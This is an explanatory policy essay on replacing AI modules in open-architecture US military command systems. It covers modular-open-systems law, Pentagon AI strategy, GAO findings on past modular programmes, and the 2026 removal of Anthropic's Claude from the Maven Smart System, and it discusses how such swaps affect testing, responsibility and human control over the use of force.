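# Human control when AI modules are swapped into open-architecture military command systems

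## What does it mean to swap an AI module in a military command system?

A military command system is the network of people, computers and communications that turns sensor reports into orders for units and weapons. Software does a growing share of this work, and some of that software is now artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that have learned from data to recognise objects, rank options or propose plans. Armed forces, above all those of the United States, are building these systems from separate parts with published interfaces, so that one company's AI component can replace another's without changing the rest of the system. The effect of a swap on testing, responsibility and human control over the use of force depends first on what the component does, what supplies its inputs and what receives its outputs.

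### From sensor to weapon

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, collects data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, electronic-warfare feeds, allied intelligence and civilians reporting through chatbots. Software of this kind has to work out which reports concern the same object, put everything on a shared map, keep friendly aircraft out of each other's way and assign tasks. The United States relies heavily on the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. However, CSIS describes Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting and doubts that it can run a whole battle.

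Stripped down, the path from sensor to weapon has five steps, and a different vendor could supply the module for each one.

| Module | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Radar returns, video, radio intercepts | One track per object, with position, speed and margin of error |
| Target classifier | Tracks and images | A label for each object and a confidence score |
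| Target prioritiser | Labelled tracks and the commander's priorities | A ranked list of possible targets |
| Weapon-to-target pairing | The ranked list, plus the place, range and stock of available weapons | One or more weapon options for each target |
| Operator display | The output of the other four | A picture for a person, and that person's approval or refusal |

Suppose a radar picks up a vehicle on a road at dusk while a drone films the same stretch. The fusion module joins the two reports into one track. The classifier labels it a mobile missile launcher with a confidence of 0.87, the prioritiser ranks it third on a list of eleven, and the pairing module proposes a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target) already in the air nearby. The display module shows an officer an icon, a rank and a recommendation, and the officer has perhaps a minute to accept or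 refuse. The other four modules have shaped what the display shows, and the officer has seen none of them at work. Real systems have more parts, and data also flows backwards along the chain, but these five steps are enough to show where a change to one module can affect another.

A public example of the pairing step is DASH 2, an experiment the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six industry teams and one military team each built AI software to choose the best available weapon against a target that someone had already identified. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, a news release from the Department of War (a second name for the Department of Defense since September 2025), reports that the software answered in under ten seconds. Two of the vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 options per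 problem. According to the department, the software's accuracy was on a par with that of human crews, but the release doesn't give the crews' score or explain how solutions were judged valid.

The links in such a chain can have different owners. The radar may belong to an army air-defence battery, the drone may belong to the air force and the munition may come from a ship. Engineers call this a system of systems, meaning separately built and managed systems that are linked to do together what none can do alone. The integrator, which can be a company or the government itself, joins the systems and is responsible for making them work together.

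### What makes a part replaceable

A module does one job within a larger system, and engineers can remove or replace it through a defined interface. The interface is the agreed form in which two modules exchange data and commands. Both ideas are also used outside the military. MITRE's *Build a Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA)*, a short guide from a non-profit that advises the US government, explains them with Lego bricks, which differ but have standard studs, so any two will join.

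The Department of Defense (2025) sets out stricter terms in its guidebook on the modular open systems approach (MOSA), the policy of building from such parts. US law now requires defence programmes to follow this approach as far as practicable. Under the statutory definition, a modular system can run without some other specific system running at the same time, communicate across its boundaries, and be taken apart and recombined in new ways. Its interfaces need a clear description of their form, their function and the content that flows across them. Between the classifier and the prioritiser, for example, the description might call for a track number, a label from a fixed list and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Any classifier that sends such messages will fit. The guidebook's definition of an interface also covers connections between a person and a system, so the operator's screen is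 an interface too.

In a closed architecture, the builder keeps the details of these connections private, and other companies cannot easily replace a part. The Pentagon has often bought weapons that only one contractor can update or maintain, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. An open architecture uses published, widely supported standards at its key interfaces, so that independent suppliers can build parts that fit. GAO compares this to a wall socket, which accepts any brand of appliance. NAVAIR's *Avionics Architecture Team (AAT)*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, lists eleven standards and reference designs for military systems, including the Universal Command and Control Interface and the Autonomous Government Reference Architecture.

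Openness is a matter of degree. A large system can have thousands of interfaces, and managing open standards at all of them would be costly and impractical, so GAO advises programmes to choose the interfaces where parts are likely to change, often fail, or must work with other systems. Where no open standard exists, the government can buy the rights to the interface data instead. Openness also creates a security risk, since adversaries can study the interfaces that suppliers can read and look for weaknesses.

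The wall socket comparison fits how an AI module connects, but not what it sends. Electricity is the same whichever power station made it, but two classifiers can both send a correctly formatted "launcher, 0.87" while one is right far more often than the other when it reports that number. The Department of Defense guidebook uses a separate term, interchangeability, for items that perform equivalently and that engineers can exchange without altering the parts next to them. A shared interface does not guarantee this, and buyers usually don't want it from AI, because they buy a new model to get different performance. For an AI module, somebody therefore has to show in each case that developers can change functions "with limited or no impact to the rest of the system", as the guidebook promises.

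### Four kinds of swap

For the purposes of human control, a swap is any change that puts different AI behaviour into a working system. Four kinds occur in practice, and some are much more visible than others.

A vendor's new version of its own module can have a large effect, even if it looks like routine maintenance because the contract, product name and interface stay the same. According to the Department of War, a single adjustment to one algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. An edit of the same size could as easily lower that share, and no one could tell from the format of the module's messages.

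The integrator may instead bring in a rival vendor's product. The model, its training data and the people who understand it then all change at once, and everyone involved knows about the change. In DASH 2, seven teams worked on the same function, which shows how rival products can arise. However, its final demonstrations compared crews with AI help to crews without it, so they did not test what happens when one product replaces another in a running system.

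A new module can add a function without replacing an existing module. After DASH 2, the Air Force planned another experiment in which machines would generate whole courses of action and describe their risks and likely gains. In the five-module chain, such a tool might sit between the pairing module and the display. The five original modules would remain unchanged, but the officer would choose among plans instead of weapons.

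The last kind is a change of prompts or settings around an unchanged model. If the prioritiser is a language model, it works from written instructions (the prompt), and a staff officer can rewrite a line of them in a minute. If the display hides every object that the classifier scores below 0.8, an administrator can lower the limit to 0.6, and the officer will see more candidates, including more wrong ones. Nothing has strictly been replaced, and an inventory of the installed software would not change. This kind still belongs with the other three because the same input now leads to a different recommendation. It takes the least effort of the four and is the easiest to miss.

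### Where decision support ends and a weapon begins

US policy on autonomy in weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapon systems mainly by what the human operator does, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either single targets or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify as a specific group.

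The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the more familiar "loop" terms. The human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets alone.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. The DASH 2 tools were of this kind. The directive has no category for such systems, and it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But the functions that the Department of Defense lists under semi-autonomous weapons include tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected ones, which is roughly what the middle of the five-module chain does. The same classifier could therefore fall under the directive when it is part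 of a missile battery's fire control, and arguably outside it when it runs on a server at headquarters and sends its results to the same battery.

CSIS wants to close that gap by classifying software itself as an autonomous weapon system if it can select targets and engage them, through the weapons it commands, without a further human step. This follows the directive's own test, which is based on function rather than hardware. The CSIS definition would still exclude the five-module chain as long as an officer has to approve each strike. The paper also proposes covering any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its own definition and hard to delimit. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is more cautious and asks for clearer definitions within the existing scheme, but it also finds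 that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation don't clearly fit the present categories.

The Just Security article also gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", and its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. According to the article, a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is operating as a semi-autonomous one because its makers and users have chosen to run it that way. A change of settings or procedure could therefore move such a weapon from one category to another without a new model.

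These definitions may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. That deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public.

### Judgment and control

One of the two phrases that dominate the debate over the human role is the American "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that what counts as appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does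 not require manual control.

Many other states, along with campaigners and scholars, prefer "meaningful human control", by which they broadly mean that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Just Security points out that neither phrase has an agreed definition, and people often use them interchangeably. But they imply different requirements. A commander can exercise judgment hours in advance by choosing where and when a weapon may operate, then leave the rest to the machine, whereas control in the fuller sense requires that people can still influence what happens next. Both depend on people knowing how the system behaves, and swapping a module can change that behaviour between one shift and the next.

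When a rival vendor's classifier replaces the old one in a command system, someone must decide whether to retest only the classifier or the whole chain, including the officer at the display. If a vehicle struck the next morning turns out to be a bus, an inquiry will have to establish who is responsible. The candidates include the new vendor, the maker of the prioritiser that relied on the new scores, the integrator and the officer. If the officer spent a year learning when to doubt the old classifier's score of 0.87 and has had only one night with the new one, it is also unclear who is in control.

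## Why does the Pentagon want interchangeable AI, and did earlier modular programmes work?

The Pentagon wanted replaceable parts long before it used much AI. According to GAO, the department began encouraging open specifications for weapon electronics about 30 years ago, in large part to save money. Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for roughly 70% of its lifetime cost, so a contractor that is the only one able to repair or upgrade it has a strong bargaining position for decades. Congress later added speed as a reason. The Department of Defense's guidebook on the modular open systems approach (MOSA) notes that in fiscal year 2016 the House Armed Services Committee called the acquisition system "not sufficiently agile". Congress passed the first binding MOSA requirement in December 2016.

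Both reasons apply to AI, where one company's model can overtake another's within months. But almost all experience with modular buying comes from ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles.

### What Congress requires

Section 4401 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, requires major defence programmes that passed an early approval point after January 1, 2019 to use MOSA "to the maximum extent practicable". In 2021 Congress extended the duty to all other defence acquisition programmes. The wording allows exceptions, but a major programme can go without MOSA only if the official who approves each phase determines in writing that it is not practicable.

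Congress defined MOSA as both a business and a technical strategy. A programme must build from replaceable modules, follow the rules on technical data rights elsewhere in Title 10, and have its interfaces verified as complying with widely supported standards, if suitable ones exist.

If none exists, the contractor has to provide a description of the interface instead. For the link between the target classifier and the target prioritiser in the five-module chain, the classifier's vendor would deliver a machine-readable description of valid messages, which a rival could use to check its own messages. It would also relate this description to interfaces the department already holds and document what each field is for. The programme office then places the material in a government repository, where authorised companies can consult it but may not share it.

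The 2021 provisions require programme officers to identify the modules in a weapon system, the information that should pass between them and the purpose of the exchange, such as fire control. Officers must also name a default configuration. One of the provisions' declared aims is "diverse and recomposable kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so Congress intended the path from sensor to weapon to be rearrangeable.

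The detailed interface rules cover weapon systems. The Under Secretary responsible for acquisition may extend them to other software, but the statute's examples are business and cybersecurity systems, so it is unclear whether the rules cover a targeting tool that runs on a headquarters server. A larger gap is that the verification in the statutory definition covers only the interfaces, not whether a score of 0.87 from one vendor deserves the same trust as a score of 0.87 from another.

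### What programme managers have to do

The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 sets out steps for meeting these duties. A programme office sets measurable objectives, such as lower lifetime cost or faster upgrades, and breaks the system into self-contained functions. Engineers then find the points where those functions exchange data, define the formats and protocols at each point, and adopt open standards where they can. Developers have to verify and certify that the result conforms to the chosen standards.

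The plan must also appear in the purchasing documents, from the first comparison of alternatives to the request for proposals. The acquisition strategy should describe which capabilities the programme expects to add, remove or replace later, and how it will handle intellectual property. If MOSA is not feasible or costs too much, the systems engineering plan should explain why. The Defense Standardization Program's *Tri-Service Memo Updates MOSA Guidance* (2025) describes a memorandum of December 17, 2024, that also ordered the services' acquisition chiefs to update their guidance and report which MOSA work they share.

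Government reference architectures are one way to reduce dependence on a single supplier. The government, instead of the prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract), writes a template that sets which functions a class of systems has and how they connect, and every bidder builds to it. The Autonomous Government Reference Architecture on the Navy's list of standards is an example. Interface rights can reduce the same dependence contract by contract. Under defence procurement rules, officials should consider alternatives to buying a vendor's source code, such as technical data sufficient for a modular approach. The government then gets a description of how the vendor's software connects to other components, while the vendor keeps its algorithm.

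Applied to AI, this bargain would usually leave a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and its training data with the company. The government could then replace a model freely, even if it had never been able to examine one. This would strengthen the government's bargaining position but do little to help an officer who wants to know why the new classifier labels vehicles as launchers when the old one labelled them as lorries.

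The guidebook also lists lower test requirements and the reuse of test data as benefits of MOSA. That is plausible for a power supply. When engineers replace an AI module, they can reuse tests of the connection, but the old model's test results don't show what mistakes the new model makes.

Britain and NATO have taken a similar course. The British Ministry of Defence's Generic Vehicle Architecture, published as Defence Standard 23-009, sets common electronic, power and physical interfaces for land vehicles. NATO's counterpart is a standardisation agreement, STANAG 4754. Another NATO agreement, STANAG 4586, defines interfaces that let one control station operate drones from different makers. The ministry has also developed Pyramid, a reference architecture for aircraft software. All four deal mainly with how parts divide up the work and connect.

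### How the policy reached AI

The Department of War (2026) applied the policy to AI in a January 9 strategy memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. Hegseth wrote that system architectures must allow component replacement "at commercial velocity". Managers who buy AI have to enforce modular open architectures and publish interfaces and documentation good enough for outside companies to integrate their products "without prime contractor support".

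Those last words go further than the statute. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, an online copy of the law with summaries, describes section 4403 as requiring enough documentation for third parties to integrate modules. The law doesn't require them to do so without the prime contractor. Hegseth has a clear reason to want to go further, since a prime contractor whose help is indispensable can charge for it or refuse it. But the prime contractor is often also the company that has seen all the parts run together. Without it, the government or the new vendor has to learn how the parts behave together, and interface documentation covers only a small part of that.

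Hegseth also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Vendors' release dates therefore determine the military's deadlines. If four vendors each released a major model every three months, a command system that kept all four up to date would take in sixteen new models a year, with a month to check each one.

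A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the department's research chief can waive requirements that don't come from statute. The blockers Hegseth listed include data sharing, contracting, authorisations to operate (the security permissions that software needs before it can run on military networks), and test, evaluation and certification. The board cannot waive MOSA, because Congress enacted it, but it can waive the department's own rules. The duty to make modules replaceable is therefore harder to set aside than many of the checks that apply when someone replaces one.

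Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment. Most readers will take it in the AI research sense, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend, although it could also mean agreement between departments. If he meant the research sense, Hegseth accepted that some models will behave in ways nobody intended. That may be reasonable for software that drafts reports. But the same memorandum also launches Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and it sets no different balance of risks for that work.

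To measure success, Hegseth asked in the memorandum for figures on deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, and he wants continued funding for each effort to depend on them. Measuring the effect on missions might reveal some failures, but he didn't ask for a count of the faults that follow a model change.

Two further demands affect how easily models can be replaced. The office must set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, and AI contracts must include standard language allowing "any lawful use". If every vendor accepts the same terms, commanders can switch models without the new supplier forbidding something the old one permitted.

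### Several vendors by order of the president

Five months later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump accused earlier administrations of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The purpose was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to people in national security. By the same deadline, the agencies were to start joint exchanges of data and models for shared tasks.

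NSPM-11 sets stricter requirements for models than Hegseth's January strategy. In it, Trump wants national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The two texts are hard to reconcile if a model arrives on day 30 and its behaviour is still poorly understood, because an official could cite the strategy to justify deploying it or NSPM-11 to justify holding it back.

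The Pentagon was already seeking several AI suppliers in July 2025, when it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Yet in September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as calling multiple models the "number one idea". The department was by then removing Anthropic's models after a dispute over terms of use, but Michael said the argument would hold without any dispute, because a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals. His account suggests that contracts with several suppliers do not by themselves prevent dependence on one, since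 the department had four AI companies under contract but depended on one of them for the systems he had in mind.

Trump's 120 days ran out on October 3, 2026. No revised procurement process issued under that order appears to be public, though the agencies may have changed internal rules without announcing it. Several steps from the same months point in the same direction:

- On August 31 officials announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).
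- On October 20 the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, issued templates for buying large language models. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, they carry out a 2025 executive order on "ideological neutrality" in AI.
- On October 23 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to speed up the security accreditation of vendors' software. The Army plans to have frontier AI models help with the testing, as Mitchell reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (2026).

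None of this makes AI interchangeable in a command system. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously in September complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface for other software to call its models, and that users couldn't build agents on it. Staff could choose between chatbots, but engineers couldn't use the portal to swap one model for another inside a larger system.

Tenaglia's guidance says contracting officers must get enough information to judge whether a model complies with the executive order. An attachment warns that how much they can get depends on the contractor's place in the supply chain. Companies close to the original developer generally know more, Harper reports. This applies to any system built from several companies' parts, where an integrator that resells another company's model may be unable to answer the buyer's questions about it.

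### What GAO found in 20 programmes

GAO's January 2025 review examined how far 20 weapon programmes followed the policy, all of them begun after Congress required MOSA by law. Nine were major defence programmes, and eleven were on a faster route for building prototypes or fielding equipment within five years. Fourteen reported using MOSA to at least some extent, including all six Army programmes.

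That count may overstate how far the policy has taken hold, because the 14 programmes were describing themselves and the label covered very different designs. Some had planned the whole system around competitive upgrades, while others only wanted it to work with outside equipment. The B-52 bomber's new radar is one of the six that did not use MOSA, because officials thought it too expensive to open up an existing proprietary design, though its displays have open interfaces.

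None of the 20 programmes had formally analysed the costs and benefits of MOSA. Department policy didn't explicitly require it, so managers mostly based their decisions on near-term cost and schedule, while any savings from modularity come years later. Most programmes had also left key elements of MOSA planning out of their acquisition documents. The military departments had not worked out how much money and expertise the approach would need, and the department didn't coordinate programmes well enough to secure the savings from common parts.

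GAO made 14 recommendations, and the department agreed with them. In a June 2025 report, GAO again found that most programmes reported using MOSA, but that few fully combined it with the other practices leading companies use to develop products quickly.

This evidence is only indirect for AI modules, because the sample consists mainly of aircraft, missiles, satellites, sensors and a frigate. GAO also picked the programmes by type, service and starting date, so the figure of 14 out of 20 cannot be generalised to the whole department. Department policy did not explain how the MOSA duty applies to programmes on the faster route. That finding is relevant to AI modules because a force that wants new models every few weeks will favour fast routes.

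### Future Combat Systems: interfaces for things that did not exist

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest acquisition programme the US Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to equip an entire brigade with a new family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and other systems, linked by an information network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2007 report, counts 14 weapon systems in addition to the network. The Army developed all of these from scratch and at the same time, along with the doctrine for using them.

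The Army hired Boeing as lead systems integrator because the job was so large, Francis (2009) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of GAO in *Defense Acquisitions*. The payment terms worried GAO because Boeing could collect most of its costs and fees before anyone knew whether the brigade would work, and keep them even if the result fell far short of the Army's goals. In its other 2007 report on the programme, GAO pointed out that most cost growth in weapon programmes comes after engineers settle the detailed design at the critical design review. The Army replied that it had designed the fees to encourage good performance early on.

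Robert Gates, then defence secretary, recommended cancelling Future Combat Systems (FCS) in 2009, after what Nextgov's *Future Combat Systems* (2009) describes as major delays and cost overruns. GAO had already found that the programme lacked firm requirements, mature technologies, a realistic cost estimate and sufficient funding. According to Nextgov's account of the 2009 testimony, the problems had been apparent from the start. Some pieces survived in a successor programme, but GAO's 2010 review of that programme found the Army moving away from many of the FCS approaches.

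FCS never reached the stage where one working module could be replaced with another, so it can't count as a failed swap. But it does show how hard it is to define the connections between systems while the systems themselves are still changing. An engineer can't settle what a vehicle should send to the network before knowing what its sensors will detect. AI command systems have some of the same problem. The Agent Network project is meant to produce new kinds of battle-management agents, and anyone writing an interface for them today has to guess what information they will need to exchange.

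FCS also gives only partial support to Hegseth's wish to do without the prime contractor. The Army depended heavily on Boeing to define the system and integrate its parts, and paid it on terms that GAO distrusted, which supports Hegseth's suspicion of prime contractors. But the Army had turned to Boeing because of the programme's scope and schedule, and the parts would still have needed integrating if the interfaces had been published.

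### The Littoral Combat Ship: packages that stayed put

The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship comes closer to a swap. It consists of a basic ship, called the seaframe, and a mission package that equips it for one main job at a time: fighting small surface craft, clearing mines or hunting submarines. In principle, the Navy could turn a minehunter into a submarine hunter by changing the package.

The Navy planned to spend more than $25 billion acquiring the ships through fiscal year 2035, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), which warned that recurring cost growth and delays had already put the promised capabilities at risk. GAO (2021) reported plans to spend about $61 billion more on operating and maintaining them.

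The packages arrived late because, according to GAO, the Navy had defined early versions poorly and development problems continued. USS Freedom carried only the surface-warfare package on its ten-month deployment in 2013, and mechanical problems cut its time at sea. The deployment left the ship's main selling point untested, and GAO concluded that the Navy still had no operational data on deployments with the other two packages.

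Changing a package was also inconvenient because the ship had to return to port. gCaptain's *Unreleased GAO Report Deals Latest Blow to Troubled LCS Program* reports that Navy officials doubted this was practical. A commander who needs a minehunter next week may not want to send a ship away to be converted. By late 2017 the Navy had largely given up on frequent changes. Under its plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program* (2017), a given ship might rarely or never change its package.

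Some of the ship's problems had little to do with modules. In *Littoral Combat Ship and Frigate*, Francis (2016) told the Senate that the case for the programme had weakened over 15 years, and that the Navy had abandoned early on its plan to experiment with two prototypes. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) found that the fleet had still not demonstrated the capabilities its mission requires. Operational tests had raised doubts about the ships' ability to defend themselves and the reliability of essential equipment.

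The Navy paid for the ability to swap packages but hardly used it. The slot was ready years before any reliable package was available, and once packages existed, the time and movement needed to swap them discouraged people from doing so.

### Have later standards done better?

Supporters of MOSA can reasonably argue that neither programme failed because its parts were replaceable. GAO attributed the failure of FCS to immature technology and unsettled requirements, and the problems with the ship's packages to poor definition and difficult development. A badly run programme with closed interfaces would have had the same problems and would also have depended on a single supplier.

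They can also point to newer programmes that begin with established standards. For its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, the Army studied what drives maintenance costs in existing aircraft, developed an open framework with industry and universities, and judged competing bids partly on how well they fitted it. The Army's new helicopter engine has interfaces that follow open standards or government-owned specifications. Officials told GAO that this makes problems less likely when they install the engine on aircraft from different builders. The Space Force uses common communication interfaces across large groups of satellites and expects to replace portions of them more cheaply as technology improves.

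These designs are sensible, and the satellites may be the closest parallel to AI, since the Space Force plans from the outset to replace them in batches. But officials mostly gave GAO reasons and expectations. Without formal cost-benefit analyses, there is no baseline for checking whether replacement costs less, as expected. The reply explains why modular design wasn't to blame for two famous failures, but showing that the later standards have worked would require a record of completed replacements, with costs and faults before and after.

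The physical obstacle that kept the Navy from swapping modules hardly exists for AI. A Littoral Combat Ship had to sail to port for a new package, but an administrator can install a new model over a network and do it again the following month. Most of the remaining delay comes from testing, certification and permission to run on military networks, all of which appear on Hegseth's list of blockers.

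## What has happened when AI modules were exchanged in practice?

The best-documented exchange of an AI model in a working command system began with a contract dispute. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Claude was then running inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting, which US forces were about to use heavily in a war with Iran. The military had six months to replace it. Two Air Force programmes, one for uncrewed jets and one for battle-planning software, provide shorter comparisons from outside a war.

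### What Claude did inside Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested over military AI, and the data company Palantir took over soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Palantir is now the integrator of the Maven Smart System, the project's best-known product. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

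Maven puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. On the same screen, a user can select a possible target, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). As Maven replaces more systems, more people will notice when something inside it changes.

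CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. But the smaller cell has far fewer people to spot an answer that looks wrong.

Claude powered all of Maven's language functions until the dispute. Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which includes separate tools for analysing documents, building assistants and building functions without writing code. Maven also uses a language model to search the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that such models can take in thousands of detections from computer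 vision, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Palantir's commercial customers can choose among many models, but on classified networks Anthropic was the first frontier company whose models were available.

In the five-module chain described earlier, Claude would sit mostly between the first four modules and the officer. Other models produce the yellow boxes, and a separate algorithm ranks the weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, similarly described Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting by itself, and said it had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

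That can make Claude's role sound smaller than it was. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. This is only one official's estimate, but if it is roughly right, people were relying on Claude for much more than summaries. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was giving operators real-time targeting and target priorities during the Iran campaign. There is no public information on how much of that came from Claude and how much from Maven's other models.

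### The dispute over usage limits

The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these facts as undisputed, along with the fact that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

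In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to cover. Amodei told the department that the company based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing military expertise. In March he added that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

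The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in which lawful operations its product serves, and said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, who led the department's negotiations, had two incidents in mind. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of an appeals court's opinion, media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Michael wrote that the episode made him wonder whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,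 and Amodei told the department he had no objection to that use.

If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander can't pause an operation to call a supplier. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits, or had acted to stop the use its executive asked about.

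Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

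The dispute matters for human control because changing the vendor also changed the terms of use. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare ended with Anthropic's contract, though the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons still applied. An engineer checking the interface would not have noticed the change, because the ban was only in the contract. The new terms also changed after signing. Scientific American reported that OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

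### Why one source called the swap simple

Trump's order gave the military six months for the transition. Hegseth told contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic "effective immediately", but required the company to keep serving the department during the transition. On March 3 he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A few days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all systems and networks within 180 days, by about the start of September. Amodei had offered several times to help with the handover.

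A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine said this takes minutes. But in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, two people familiar with the matter said that Maven used many prompts and workflows (fixed sequences of steps, some done by the model) built with "Claude code". One of them said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not find out how long that would take.

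Both accounts can be true because they describe different parts of the job. Palantir says its software works with any model, and that may well be true of connecting a model. But suppose a workflow uses the model to condense fifty radio intercepts into a table, and the next step reads the table's third column. The team that built the workflow will have adjusted the prompt until Claude filled in that column properly. Given the same prompt, a new model may put a caution or a second estimate there. Somebody then has to find the problem, rewrite the prompt and check every step that depends on it.

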